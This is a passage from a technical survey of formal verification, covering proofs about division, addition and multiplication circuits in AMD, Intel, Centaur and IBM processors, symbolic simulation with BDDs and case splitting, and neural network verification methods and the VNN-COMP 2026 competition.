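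The theorem assumes that the chip's adder, multiplier and rounder work correctly, and the rounder appears on both sides of the equation. It doesn't cover infinities, signed zeros or the special codes for invalid results. AMD tested those cases exhaustively.

### The AMD K7: from numbers to bits

A later AMD processor, the K7, divided directly in hardware, so a proof could no longer treat floating-point multiplication as a basic operation. David Russinoff modelled the K7's multiplication, division and square root at the register-transfer level. His basic operations were logical functions of bit strings and the addition and multiplication of integers. The specification was still about numbers, so his *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance* builds a theory that connects bit strings to numbers.

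Many of its lemmas are simple. For example, if you shift a number x left by n places and combine it by a logical OR with a number y less than 2ⁿ, the result is 2ⁿx + y, because no two 1s share a position. Thus 101000 OR 011 is 101011, or 40 + 3 = 43. With enough lemmas of this kind, one can translate statements about wires into statements about arithmetic. Russinoff gave ACL2 about 250 definitions and 3,000 lemmas, plus a library from his earlier work on the K5. A person could check most of the steps by hand, but verifying the accuracy of the lookup tables took roughly 100,000 table accesses and a million arithmetic operations.

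Early attempts at the proof revealed two design flaws that tests with about 80 million vectors had not detected. This is probably the clearest evidence from these projects that proof found errors testing had missed. Even if all the vectors had been random inputs to a single operation, passing them would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 27 million, at 95% confidence.

Russinoff derived his model from a C program that AMD had used for early testing, so the theorem applies to the K7 only if the model matches the final circuit.

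### Intel's IA-64: an error bound and a list of hard cases

Intel moved division into software in its IA-64 architecture, first used in the Itanium processor. The processor supplies a rough reciprocal with at most 11 significant bits, and a short sequence of fused multiply-adds turns it into a quotient. Intel published recommended sequences for programmers. *Formal verification of IA-64 division algorithms* describes how Harrison proved them correct in HOL Light, a prover that reduces every proof to very simple logical steps.

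Suppose an algorithm has calculated a value very close to a/b and is about to round it to nearest. The result will be correct unless a halfway point between two representable numbers lies between the calculated value and a/b. So it helps to know how close a quotient can come to a halfway point c. The difference a/b − c is (a − bc)/b. If a, b and c have a fixed number of digits, a − bc is a whole multiple of some smallest unit, so unless it is zero, its size is at least that unit. When significands have p bits, any nonzero gap between a/b and c is at least 1/2²ᵖ⁺² of the quotient. The same holds for gaps between a/b and representable numbers, which matter in the other rounding modes.

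For single precision, where p is 24, this minimum gap is 2⁻⁵⁰ of the quotient. One of Intel's algorithms works internally in a longer format, and its relative error before the last rounding is at most 2⁻⁵². Harrison treated exactly representable quotients separately. For all the others, the proof follows because the error bound is smaller than the gap.

Another single-precision algorithm processes two divisions at once and has no longer format available. Its error isn't small enough for this argument, so Harrison needed a more precise theorem about the last two operations,

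r = a − bq and q′ = q + ry,

where q is an approximate quotient and y an approximate reciprocal. If q is within one unit in the last place of a/b, and y has a relative error below 1/2ᵖ, then rounding to nearest gives the correct q′. Peter Markstein had proved a similar theorem at IBM, but his required y to be the correctly rounded reciprocal. Harrison noticed that the proof did not use all of this.

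It remains to show that y is accurate enough for every divisor. The method is easiest to see with very short significands. Let p be 4, so that the significand of the divisor b is a whole number from 8 to 15 and the relative error of y must be below 1/16, or 16/256. Suppose an error analysis has shown that y has a relative error of at most 2/256 before its final rounding. The reciprocals of 9 to 15 lie between 1/16 and 1/8, where representable numbers are 1/128 apart, so rounding adds an error of at most 1/256. As a share of 1/b, this is b/256. The total relative error is therefore at most

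(b + 2)/256,

which is below 16/256 for every divisor up to 13. The divisor 8 causes no trouble either, because 1/8 is exactly representable. The bound leaves only 14 and 15 unsettled.

The reciprocal of 14 is 9.14/128. Any value within the permitted error rounds to 9/128, whose relative error is only 4/256. The reciprocal of 15 is 8.53/128, which is so close to the halfway point 8.5/128 that the rounded result depends on exactly what the algorithm calculates. One Newton–Raphson step from 9/128 gives 8.508/128, which rounds to 9/128, with an acceptable error of 14/256. A step from 8/128 gives exactly 8.5/128, a tie that rounds to the even choice, 8/128, with an error of 16/256, which is just too large. Both calculations satisfy the original bound of 2/256, so that bound alone can't prove that the error after rounding is acceptable.

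The difference can make a division round incorrectly. To calculate 8/15 with y = 8/128, which is 1/16, the algorithm starts with q = 8 × 1/16 = 1/2. The remainder r is 8 − 7.5 = 1/2, and q + ry is 17/32, exactly halfway between the neighbours 1/2 and 9/16. Rounding to even returns 1/2, but the true quotient, 0.5333…, is closer to 9/16. With y = 9/128, the algorithm starts with q = 9/16, and q + ry is 0.5317, which is just above the halfway point of 0.53125 and correctly rounds to 9/16.

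Harrison's calculation for the real algorithm has the same form. The error in y before rounding is at most 165/2⁴⁸, so the bound proves the requirement for all but the 165 largest of the 8,388,608 divisor significands. He programmed HOL Light to compute y for each of those 165, and all of them met the requirement. If one had failed, the quotient might still have been right, but proving it would have taken more work.

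In single precision, a computer could try all 8.4 million divisor significands. The longest IA-64 format, with 64-bit significands, has about 9 × 10¹⁸, so reducing them to a short list matters much more there. Harrison's weaker condition on y also helped designers. A further analysis, which he had not formalized, suggested that y is not the correctly rounded reciprocal for exactly 12 divisor significands, so Markstein's theorem could not have justified this algorithm. For the longest format, the new theorems justified a sequence that finishes one multiply-add sooner.

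Oracle later used error bounds in a similar way to make hardware smaller. In *Formal Verification of Division and Square Root Implementations, an Oracle Report* (2016), Rager, Ebergen and colleagues verified a divider that multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factors until the denominator is nearly 1. They wrote the final error as a polynomial in the errors of the table lookup and of each truncated multiplication, and calculated the range it could take. They could then try smaller tables and check whether the proof still held. They reduced the division table by half and the square root table by three quarters, and verified their calculations with ACL2.

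Harrison's proofs assume that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. They also can't prevent someone from copying a sequence wrongly into a compiler, so Intel kept extensive test suites as well.

### The Pentium 4: a proof about the circuit itself

For the Pentium 4, Intel's engineers proved a theorem about the circuit description that the company was using to build the chip. Kaivola and Kohatsu's *Proof Engineering in the Large* describes the divider as an SRT design that produces two quotient bits per clock cycle. The divider has more than 7,000 one-bit latches, and its source code is about an inch thick when printed. It performs about twenty variants of division, remainder and square root.

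The top-level statement is that if a division starts, the operands N and D are within the range that the hardware handles, the surrounding circuits follow the expected protocol, and the divider is in a normal internal state, then the output W will equal N/D, correctly rounded. The "if" part is a precondition on the signals when the calculation begins, and the "then" part is a postcondition on the signals when it ends. A large calculation can be split into stages, each with its own precondition and postcondition. If the postcondition of one stage guarantees the precondition of the next, a theorem prover can combine the proofs of the two stages.

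The stages are passes through a loop, so Kaivola and Kohatsu needed a loop invariant. For the significands, it is

N = QᵢD + Rᵢ/2ⁱ and Rᵢ < 2D,

where Qᵢ is the part of the quotient found so far and Rᵢ is the remainder. They explain it using simple binary long division, in which each new digit q is 0 or 1. One pass replaces Q with Q + q/2ⁱ and R with 2(R − qD). Substituting these into the right-hand side gives

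QD + qD/2ⁱ + 2(R − qD)/2ⁱ⁺¹ = QD + R/2ⁱ,

which is N again.

The invariant contains the product QD, and BDDs cope badly with multiplication. Kaivola and Kohatsu therefore didn't ask the automatic tools to check it at every pass. They divided the work like this:

| What they had to show | Method |
|---|---|
| The first pass establishes the invariant | Automatic circuit check |
| Each later pass changes the bits of Q and R by the right rule | Automatic circuit check |
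| This rule for bits corresponds to the rule for numbers given above | Theorem prover |
| The rule for numbers preserves the invariant | Theorem prover |
| The last stage rounds the result correctly | Automatic circuit check, then theorem prover |

The automatic checks used symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit on variables that stand for many inputs at once. Each pass also had to keep the stored bits consistent with one another. The exact condition for consistency depended heavily on details of the implementation, and finding it was one of the most crucial parts of the work.

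Both methods ran inside one system, Forte. Some earlier projects had carried results from one tool to another by hand, which Kaivola and Kohatsu thought left room for unstated or misunderstood assumptions. They separately proved that the divider is always in a normal internal state when a division can start. They lacked the resources to analyze the whole processor, so they did not prove that the surrounding circuits follow the expected protocol and instead checked this assumption with existing tests.

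Kaivola and Kohatsu give two reasons for using the actual RTL, even though a proof about an idealized model of the divider would have been much easier. Engineers changed the design, sometimes several times a week, and someone would have had to keep a separate model up to date. Many real errors also come from low-level details that an idealized model would omit, including the Pentium defect and every error that their own work uncovered. If Intel's account of the defective script is right, a proof about the Pentium's table as its engineers calculated it would have succeeded even though the chip was wrong.

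The work took about two and a half person-years and found no errors in the original divider. Intel then applied the same proofs to a later version of the chip and found several subtle errors in which parallel operations interfered with each other.

### What the verifiers needed to know

The hardest parts of these proofs relied on someone who understood the algorithm. Lynch had written a proof by hand before Moore and Kaufmann began formalizing it in ACL2. Nothing in the K5 program itself indicates that its digits must be 23 places apart. For the Pentium 4, Kaivola and Kohatsu started with the abstract algorithm and used it to decide where to divide the circuit.

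The engineers then had to match the parts of the proof to the hardware. A loop invariant about Q and R is useful only if the verifier knows which signals hold Q and R, and at which clock cycle. The circuit's layout didn't help much, because designers move logic between modules to save space or gain speed. The parts of the proof rarely matched the modules, and the proof's rounding stage started inside the division loop. Still, the quantities existed somewhere in the circuit in a form the engineers could recognize.

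The IEEE standard also specified exactly what the proofs for the AMD and Intel processors had to establish, although translating its English into formal definitions took considerable work.

Other parts needed much less insight. Plain calculation was enough for ACL2 to check the K5's 128 table entries and for HOL Light to check the 165 difficult divisors. Bryant's program required only the condition that each step had to satisfy, not an explanation of why a table entry was 2. A trained network's weights also allow calculations of this kind, and the specification for an algorithmic task is just as exact. But nothing records which numbers in the network's layers, if any, correspond to the quotient and the remainder.

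## Checking circuits by symbolic simulation and case splitting

Symbolic simulation can check most operations in a processor without an invariant like those in the divider proofs. A program runs the circuit on variables instead of particular numbers, which gives a formula for each output bit, and compares these formulas with the specification. The main limit is the size of the formulas. When they grow too large, engineers can split the inputs into cases or cut the circuit into stages.

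### A binary decision diagram for three inputs

The program usually stores each formula as a binary decision diagram (BDD), the kind of graph that Bryant used to check one step of the Pentium's division. Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022), in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation*, illustrate BDDs with a circuit that computes a OR (b AND NOT c). If the inputs come in alphabetical order, the graph has three tests:

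| Test | If it is 0 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | Test b | Output 1 |
| b | Output 0 | Test c |
| c | Output 1 | Output 0 |

The program builds the graph gate by gate. It starts with a one-test graph for each input. It swaps the two outputs of the graph for c to get NOT c, combines the result with b, and then combines that with a. After each gate, it merges duplicate parts and removes tests that don't affect the output.

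Suppose a designer builds (a OR b) AND (a OR NOT c) instead. The gates are different but the graph is the same, so the two circuits agree on all eight inputs. If the designer misplaces the brackets and builds (a OR b) AND NOT c, the graph is different. The program can then build a third graph that outputs 1 wherever the first two disagree. Its only path to 1 has a = 1 and c = 1, so the circuit fails on exactly those inputs.

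The order of the tests can greatly affect a BDD's size. For a circuit that checks whether two 16-bit words are equal, the BDD needs 48 tests if it tests the first bit of each word, then the second bit of each, and so on, because it has to keep track of only one bit at a time. If it tests the whole first word before the second, it has to keep track of all 16 bits and needs 196,605 tests. A good order places the bits that the circuit combines near each other.

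### Variables and unknown values

An ordinary logic simulator passes 0s and 1s through the gates. A symbolic simulator also passes BDDs through them, so one run covers every combination of values of the variables. It also uses a value X for a signal that could be either 0 or 1. An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, because the unknown input can't affect the result, but with inputs 1 and X it outputs X.

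X takes almost no memory, but it holds less information than a variable. If a signal carries the variable a, then a AND NOT a is 0. If it carries X, the same gates compute X AND X and output X, because the simulator doesn't record that both unknowns came from the same signal.

A 0 or 1 obtained with X inputs holds for every real value of those inputs. A gate outputs 0 or 1 only if that output is correct for all possible values of its unknown inputs. Replacing an X with a real value can therefore turn other Xs into 0s or 1s, but can never change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. This is true of each gate at each clock tick, and so of the whole circuit. Seger, Jones and colleagues call this property monotonicity in *An Industrially Effective Environment for Formal Hardware Verification* and base their method on it. If the simulation produces the specified output despite the unknowns, every run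 with real values produces it too. If it produces X, the circuit may be wrong, or the simulation may have started with too little information.

Unknowns can reduce the number of cases considerably. An AND gate with three inputs has eight possible input combinations, but four runs cover them all: 0XX, X0X, XX0 and 111. Seger and colleagues used the same idea on a memory inside an Intel processor, which had 128 rows of about 200 bits. Giving every stored bit its own variable would have required more than 25,000. They needed just over 200 because they gave variables only to the address and the contents of the row at that address, and left the other rows as X.

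In their method, symbolic trajectory evaluation, the user writes an assertion with two parts: the values of certain signals at certain times, and the values that should follow. For an AND gate with a delay of one tick, the assertion says that if the inputs carry a and b now, the output will carry a AND b at the next tick. Every signal that the first part leaves out starts as X, including everything stored in the circuit from earlier operations. A successful run therefore covers the operation whenever it starts and whatever the chip was doing before, as long as the stated conditions hold.

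Sometimes this starting point is too general, because it includes internal states that the chip can never reach. Engineers then have to find an invariant, a condition that every reachable state satisfies, and prove it. For the Core i7's execution cluster, the component that carries out the processor's calculations, Kaivola and colleagues needed an invariant with roughly 800 parts. It described control signals and clocks rather than the arithmetic, and the design switches many of these off to save power.

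### Discarding the irrelevant parts of a circuit

An execution unit performs many operations in shared circuitry, so a simulation of an addition can run out of memory calculating products that the addition doesn't use. Engineers can avoid this by weakening signals, which means replacing their calculated values with X. Monotonicity makes this safe, since weakening too much can make a proof fail but can't make a false statement pass. Engineers can weaken a signal throughout the run or only at chosen clock cycles. They can also tell the simulator to replace any BDD above a certain size with X. Seger and colleagues found that this crude rule works surprisingly well, typically because the BDDs that grow too large belong to parts of the circuit that don't affect the result.

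Kaivola and Bar Kama describe a program that finds the irrelevant signals automatically. Their example is a small unit in which an addition takes one cycle, a multiplication takes two, and both deliver their results on the same wires. An addition that starts in cycle 1 would collide with a multiplication that started in cycle 0, so the assertion assumes that no multiplication started in cycle 0. The control signal *valid* marks the start of an operation, and *mul* selects multiplication. In cycle 0 the two signals can have any combination of values except both being 1.

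The simulator's inputs encode this restriction. The simulator sets *valid* to a variable v and *mul* to (NOT v) AND m, where m is another variable. If v is 1, *mul* is 0, and if v is 0, *mul* can be 0 or 1, so these formulas produce only the three permitted combinations. When the circuit ANDs the two signals to detect the start of a multiplication, the result is v AND (NOT v) AND m, whose BDD is 0.

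That 0 moves through the pipeline and reaches the output in cycle 2, where it makes the selector choose the adder's result. The program works backward from the output, using constants like this one to find which signals can affect the result in each cycle. It then replaces all the others with X, which in this example removes the entire multiplier.

### Simulating one case at a time

Parametric substitution replaces the inputs with formulas that can take only the permitted values. Engineers also use it to simulate a single case of a larger problem. They could instead simulate the circuit on all inputs and discard the irrelevant ones at the end, but the BDDs might grow too large before then.

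Take two exponents of two bits each, and consider only the case where the first is larger by exactly 1. The permitted pairs are 1 and 0, 2 and 1, and 3 and 2. Two new variables, p and q, are enough to produce them:

| Bit | Formula |
|---|---|
| First exponent, high bit | p OR q |
| First exponent, low bit | p OR NOT q |
| Second exponent, high bit | p |
| Second exponent, low bit | (NOT p) AND q |

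When p and q are both 0, the exponents are 1 and 0 (01 and 00 in binary). When p = 0 and q = 1, they are 2 and 1. When p = 1, they are 3 and 2 whatever q is, so that pair comes up twice, which does no harm.

Suppose the circuit subtracts the second exponent from the first. The two low bits are always opposite, so the low bit of the difference is 1. The high bits differ only when p = 0 and q = 1, which is also the only case where the low bits produce a borrow, so the high bit of the difference is 0. The BDDs for the difference reduce to the constants 0 and 1, although the exponents are still variable. Any part of the circuit that depends only on the difference now has a fixed input.

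### Splitting floating-point addition

Case splitting is very useful for floating-point addition, because an adder has to line up the digits before adding them. In the three-digit decimal format, adding 4.57 × 10³ and 1.23 × 10¹ means shifting the smaller number two places, which gives 4.57 + 0.0123 = 4.5823, and then rounding to 4.58 × 10³. The difference between the exponents determines the shift. For any one shift, a good BDD order puts aligned bits next to each other, but different shifts align different bits, so no single order is good for every shift.

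Engineers therefore use a separate case, with its own order, for each difference that makes the significands overlap. If the difference is greater than the length of a significand, the smaller number can affect only the rounding, and one case covers all such differences on each side. Applying the division that Seger and colleagues give for numbers with the same sign to float16, with its 11-bit significands, gives 25 cases. Leaving aside zeros and other special values, each exponent has 30 possible values:

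| First exponent minus second | Cases | Pairs of exponents covered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 29 | 1 | 171 |
| −11 to 11 | 23 | 558 |
| −29 to −12 | 1 | 171 |
| Total | 25 | 900 |

Each pair of exponents stands for about a million pairs of significands, so these 25 runs cover more than 900 million additions.

Numbers with opposite signs need more cases, because their leading digits can cancel. In decimal, 10.0 − 9.99 leaves 0.01, and the adder must shift the result left by an amount that depends on the digits. Large cancellations happen only when the exponents differ by at most 1. Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2001), in *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design*, also divided such cases by the number of leading zeros in the result. For float16 this would give at most 58 cases, or 83 with the first 25. For a 64-bit significand the total would be at most 454, which fits the "several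 hundred" they report for an Intel adder.

The proof must also show that the cases cover every legal input. Jones and colleagues combined the conditions for all the cases with OR and showed that the resulting BDD reduces to the constant TRUE for all legal inputs. If someone had left out the case for a difference of 0, the BDD would have had a path to FALSE describing the missing inputs. A theorem prover then connected the adder's reference model, which had supplied the expected results, to the IEEE rounding rules.

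The split uses only exponents, signs and leading zeros, which belong to any description of floating-point addition. *Verification of Floating-Point Adders* (Chen and Bryant, 1997) had already presented a "black box" method that had reusable specifications and did not rely on knowledge of the implementation. Seger and colleagues spent about three months on the circuit checks for their first adder and another three on the theorem proving. After that, verifying a new adder took days, mostly spent updating the description of its inputs and outputs.

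The size at which an adder needs splitting depends on the tools. Seger and colleagues write that BDDs can't represent even a single-precision adder. But Swords (2008), in *Verifying Centaur's Floating Point Adder*, reports building the BDDs for one in two to four hours, though double precision was still infeasible. Kleinekathöfer, Mahzoon and Drechsler (2023) found that ordinary BDD simulation of an adder takes time exponential in its size, and that splitting at the right points in the circuit makes the time polynomial.

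### The Centaur bug

Centaur Technology, a company of about a hundred people in Texas, designed low-power, Intel-compatible processors. Its verification team also split addition into cases by exponent difference, working in the theorem prover ACL2. *A Flexible Formal Verification Framework for Industrial Scale Validation*, by Slobodová, Davis and colleagues, describes a bug the team found in the adder that affected exactly one pair of extended-precision numbers, regardless of their order.

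At most two of the 2¹⁶⁰ ordered pairs of 80-bit operands triggered this Centaur bug, a far smaller fraction than triggered the Pentium's division bug. No feasible amount of random testing would find the Centaur bug, but the proof that covers all the pairs runs in less than an hour.

Such a bug might never affect a customer, so the practical benefit of finding it is debatable. But no one could have known before the proof how rare an error would be, and the same proof would have exposed a common one.

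### Why multipliers are harder

A multiplier adds shifted copies of one number, and the bits of the other number determine which copies it adds. To multiply 13 by 11 in binary, it adds 13, 26 and 104, which are 13 shifted by zero, one and three places. A BDD variable order that suits one shift separates the bits that another shift brings together, and a multiplier uses all the shifts at once. Kaivola and Narasimhan cite Bryant's proof that BDDs for multiplication grow exponentially under any variable order in *Formal Verification of the Pentium 4 Floating-Point Multiplier*.

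Splitting on exponents doesn't help, since multiplication only adds them. Kaivola and Narasimhan instead cut the circuit between the part that produces the shifted copies, called partial products, and the part that adds them. Like many multipliers, the Pentium 4's uses Booth encoding to reduce the number of partial products. In base 4, for example, 7 becomes 2 × 4 − 1, so 6 × 7 needs only two partial products, 48 and −6.

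The proof had three parts. A BDD-based check showed that each partial product was correct for the two inputs. Another check replaced the partial products with new inputs and showed that the output was their correctly rounded sum. A theorem prover then showed that correct partial products always add up to the product of the two original inputs.

Cutting the circuit gave the second half new inputs. These could take combinations of values that the first half never produces, and the second half might not handle them correctly. Kaivola and Narasimhan therefore had to assume limits on the inputs, for example that the product of two significands lies between 1 and 4, and then prove that the first half satisfies them. They had also planned to check the addition and the rounding separately, but the BDDs for the unrounded sum grew exponentially. To their surprise, including the rounding circuit made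 the check fairly easy.

Computer algebra avoids describing each output bit separately by treating bits as numbers and gates as polynomials, so that x AND y is xy, and x XOR y is x + y − 2xy. A half adder takes two bits, x and y, and returns a sum bit s = x + y − 2xy and a carry bit c = xy. In s + 2c, the xy terms cancel, leaving x + y.

This is enough to verify a small multiplier. Let the inputs be a₀ + 2a₁ and b₀ + 2b₁. The lowest output bit, z₀, is a₀b₀. One half adder takes a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ and returns z₁ and a carry c. Another takes a₁b₁ and c and returns z₂ and z₃. The value of the output is therefore

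z₀ + 2z₁ + 4z₂ + 8z₃
= z₀ + 2z₁ + 4(a₁b₁ + c)
= a₀b₀ + 2(a₁b₀ + a₀b₁) + 4a₁b₁
= (a₀ + 2a₁)(b₀ + 2b₁).

The first step uses the identity for the second half adder, and the next uses the identity for the first. The calculation covers all 16 pairs of inputs without listing them, and the same approach works for much larger multipliers. *Analysis and Verification of Arithmetic Circuits Using Computer Algebra Approach* (Su, 2020) applies computer algebra to arithmetic circuits more generally.

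In a real multiplier, optimization can make it hard to tell where one adder ends and another begins. A program that replaces one gate at a time may then produce a huge number of terms before any of them cancel. Term rewriting is meant to avoid this by identifying the adders first and keeping each sum and carry as a single symbol. It then applies rules such as s + 2c = x + y until the circuit and the specification have the same form. Both methods depend on finding some of the circuit's arithmetic structure, which a program can often do.

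AMD continued to use theorem proving for its multipliers. Seidel (2011), in *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback*, verified a design that sends a multiplication through the same hardware up to three times. Through this work, the verifiers came to understand the circuit better and suggested improvements, at least four of which the designers adopted.

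### IBM's 585 cases

A fused multiply-add unit computes ab + c, so it combines the difficulties of multiplication and addition. In *Automatic Formal Verification of Fused-Multiply-Add FPUs* (2005), Jacobi, Weber and colleagues explained how IBM verified such units without a theorem prover. They wrote a simple reference unit of about 450 lines, compared with about 15,000 for the real one, and used a program to prove that the two always gave the same result.

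Jacobi and colleagues split the problem by the difference δ between the exponent of the product ab and the exponent of c. In double precision, the product's significand has 106 bits and c's has 53, and they overlap when δ is between −54 and 105. For 156 of these 160 values, the leading digits can't cancel much, so one case each is enough. For the other four, from −2 to 1, the unit may have to shift the result by widely varying amounts, so they divided each into 107 cases. One more case covers every δ for which the significands don't overlap. This makes 156 + 4 × 107 + 1 = 585 cases, and a program checked that they cover everything.

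They defined the cases entirely in terms of the reference unit. The real unit predicts the shift with quite different logic, but both units receive the same operands, so restricting the shift in one also restricted it in the other. Nobody had to work out how the real unit predicts its shifts.

Jacobi and colleagues replaced the multiplier in both units with variables. Some leading bits were fixed, but the variables could otherwise take any values with a sum between 1 and 4. They proved that the real multiplier's outputs satisfy these conditions, so their proof about the units covers everything the multiplier could produce. Showing that the multiplier multiplies correctly requires a separate proof, for which they refer to existing methods.

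The multiply-add cases took 73 hours of computing time in total. Some IBM units also accept denormal operands, which are numbers so small that their significands begin with zeros. These allow cancellation at many more values of δ, which raised the number of cases to about 17,000. Checking them all took 1,416 hours of computing time, or roughly a day on 50 machines. Adapting the method to another unit took less than a day of work, and the method exposed dozens of bugs across four designs.

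### What each kind of operation needs

The Core i7's execution cluster carries out more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions, the small internal steps into which the processor breaks a program's instructions. Kaivola and colleagues list the methods they needed:

| Operations | Method |
|---|---|
| Most microinstructions | Direct symbolic simulation |
| Floating-point addition and subtraction | Case splitting with parametric substitution |
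| Sums of absolute differences | Case splitting with parametric substitution |
| Most address calculations | Simulation with variables only for the selected register |
| Multiplication | Sequential decomposition, with separate proofs for successive stages |
| Division and square root | Iterative decomposition, with proofs about the passes of a loop |
| Text and string processing | Sequential decomposition and advanced parametric substitution |

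For direct simulation and case splitting, engineers need to know which signals carry the operands and the result, and when, but not what the signals in between mean. Decomposition requires them to find meaningful quantities inside the circuit. In *Formal Hardware Verification*, a talk about Intel's methods, Seger (2015) called proofs that follow a circuit's structure "very fragile", because changes to the design can break them.

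A smaller number format can move an operation from one group to the other. When Intel added float16 arithmetic to its processors, Kaivola and Bar Kama could verify all of it as a closed box. Addition and multiplication needed no case splitting. The BDDs for multiplication still grow exponentially, but with 11-bit significands they were small enough to handle. Fused multiply-add needed a large case split on the significand of the number being added, and division and square root also needed many case splits. Preparing a fused multiply-add proof took a couple of weeks, whereas the higher-precision version usually took several quarters.

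The proofs soon exposed errors. In one case, a fused multiply-add multiplied 1.375 × 2⁻¹³ by 1.0888671875 and added −1.9970703125 × 2⁻¹³. The exact result is −(1 − 2⁻¹²) × 2⁻¹⁴, which rounds to −2⁻¹⁴. The chip was in a mode that replaces very small results with zero, and the design returned zero even though 2⁻¹⁴ is just large enough to keep.

By 2021, Intel's execution clusters had more than 5,000 micro-operations. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) reports that one pass of symbolic simulation was still enough for a large majority of them. The slides *Chips with Confidence* describe arithmetic circuit verification as routine for virtually all of Intel's processor and graphics designs, and say that AMD, IBM and Centaur use similar approaches. Other companies compare a design directly with a reference model. *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating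 Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking* (Pouarz and Agrawal) describes doing this for floating-point units at ARM.

AI accelerators have larger arithmetic units that multiply many pairs of numbers and add up the products. In *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification*, Morini, Zorn and colleagues describe how Intel verifies these units from input to output against a trusted reference model. Designers often change the units to make them faster, so verification has to be quick as well as complete.

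The specification is less obvious than for a divider, because the IEEE standard doesn't fix the order in which a unit adds a long list of products or how often it rounds. The reference model has to specify both. A proof then shows that the hardware matches the model on every input, but the result may still differ from the correctly rounded value of the exact sum.

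## Splitting cases and enumerating states in neural networks

Neural network verifiers also split a problem into cases, but they usually split on the network's neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as deciding, for a given network, whether any input in a set of allowed inputs produces an output in a set of bad outputs. Such an input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network. If there is none, the network has the desired property on the whole set of allowed inputs. These inputs usually form a box, in which each input number can take any value in some interval, so there are infinitely many of them.

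### Bound propagation

Verifiers begin with bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain the network's values for every input in the box. Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2. The simplest method uses intervals. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because the calculation ignores that both neurons have the same inputs. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1, so they cannot both be 2 at once.

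Linear bounds preserve some of this connection. When z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 2)/2, which meets it at both ends. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, so y is at most 3, a tighter bound but still not tight enough. Most of the remaining slack comes from inputs where z is near 0, because the line is at 1 there and the ReLU is at 0.

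Real verifiers propagate linear bounds like these through every layer of a network, usually on a graphics processor. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner of the latest competition, α,β-CROWN, which uses gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as it can.

### Branch and bound

A ReLU is active when its input is zero or more and inactive when its input is negative. In either state it is a linear function and needs no approximation. If the bounds are too weak, the verifier picks a neuron that could be in either state, makes a case for each, and calculates the bounds again. It splits further only where it has to. This is called branch and bound. In the example it goes like this:

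| Case | What follows | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | h₁ = 0, and h₂ is at most 2 | 2 |
| First neuron active | y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 | 3 |
| Both neurons active | y = 2x₁ | 2 |
| First active, second inactive | y = x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

The second case fails, so the verifier splits it into the last two. The three cases that succeed cover every input, which proves the claim. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 1.5, the search would have found a counterexample such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y is 2.

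With k undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵏ cases. Good bounds reduce this number by showing that many neurons are always active or always inactive, and by settling some cases early so that they need no further splits. Neither is guaranteed, and Elboher and colleagues point out that proof size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A verifier can also split the input ranges. PyRAT does this on small networks and splits on ReLUs in larger ones.

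### The worst case

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof repairs gaps in a 2017 argument by other researchers.

The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c each be 0 or 1. The condition "a or b or c" then becomes

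1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. Adding up the values for all the conditions in a puzzle gives the number of conditions that hold. Asking whether this sum can equal the total number of conditions is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A few more neurons rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

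Simplifying the network does little to make verification easier. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output and, separately, for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks only four neurons wide with one input between 0 and 1. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) reports that low-precision arithmetic does not help either. Proving that a property holds for every input is the complement of searching for a counterexample, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classifies it as coNP-complete.

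Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because a program can try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs and solve a system of linear inequalities for each.

These results all concern the hardest possible networks. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools solved all of them.

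### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools competed in VNN-COMP 2026, which ended in July. The main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two of its developers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 main sets of problems, compared with 24 sets in 2026.

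These are some of the sets, with the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advice for stated ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Same label for a box of points around a sentence's rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions hold in every state | 12 of 12 |
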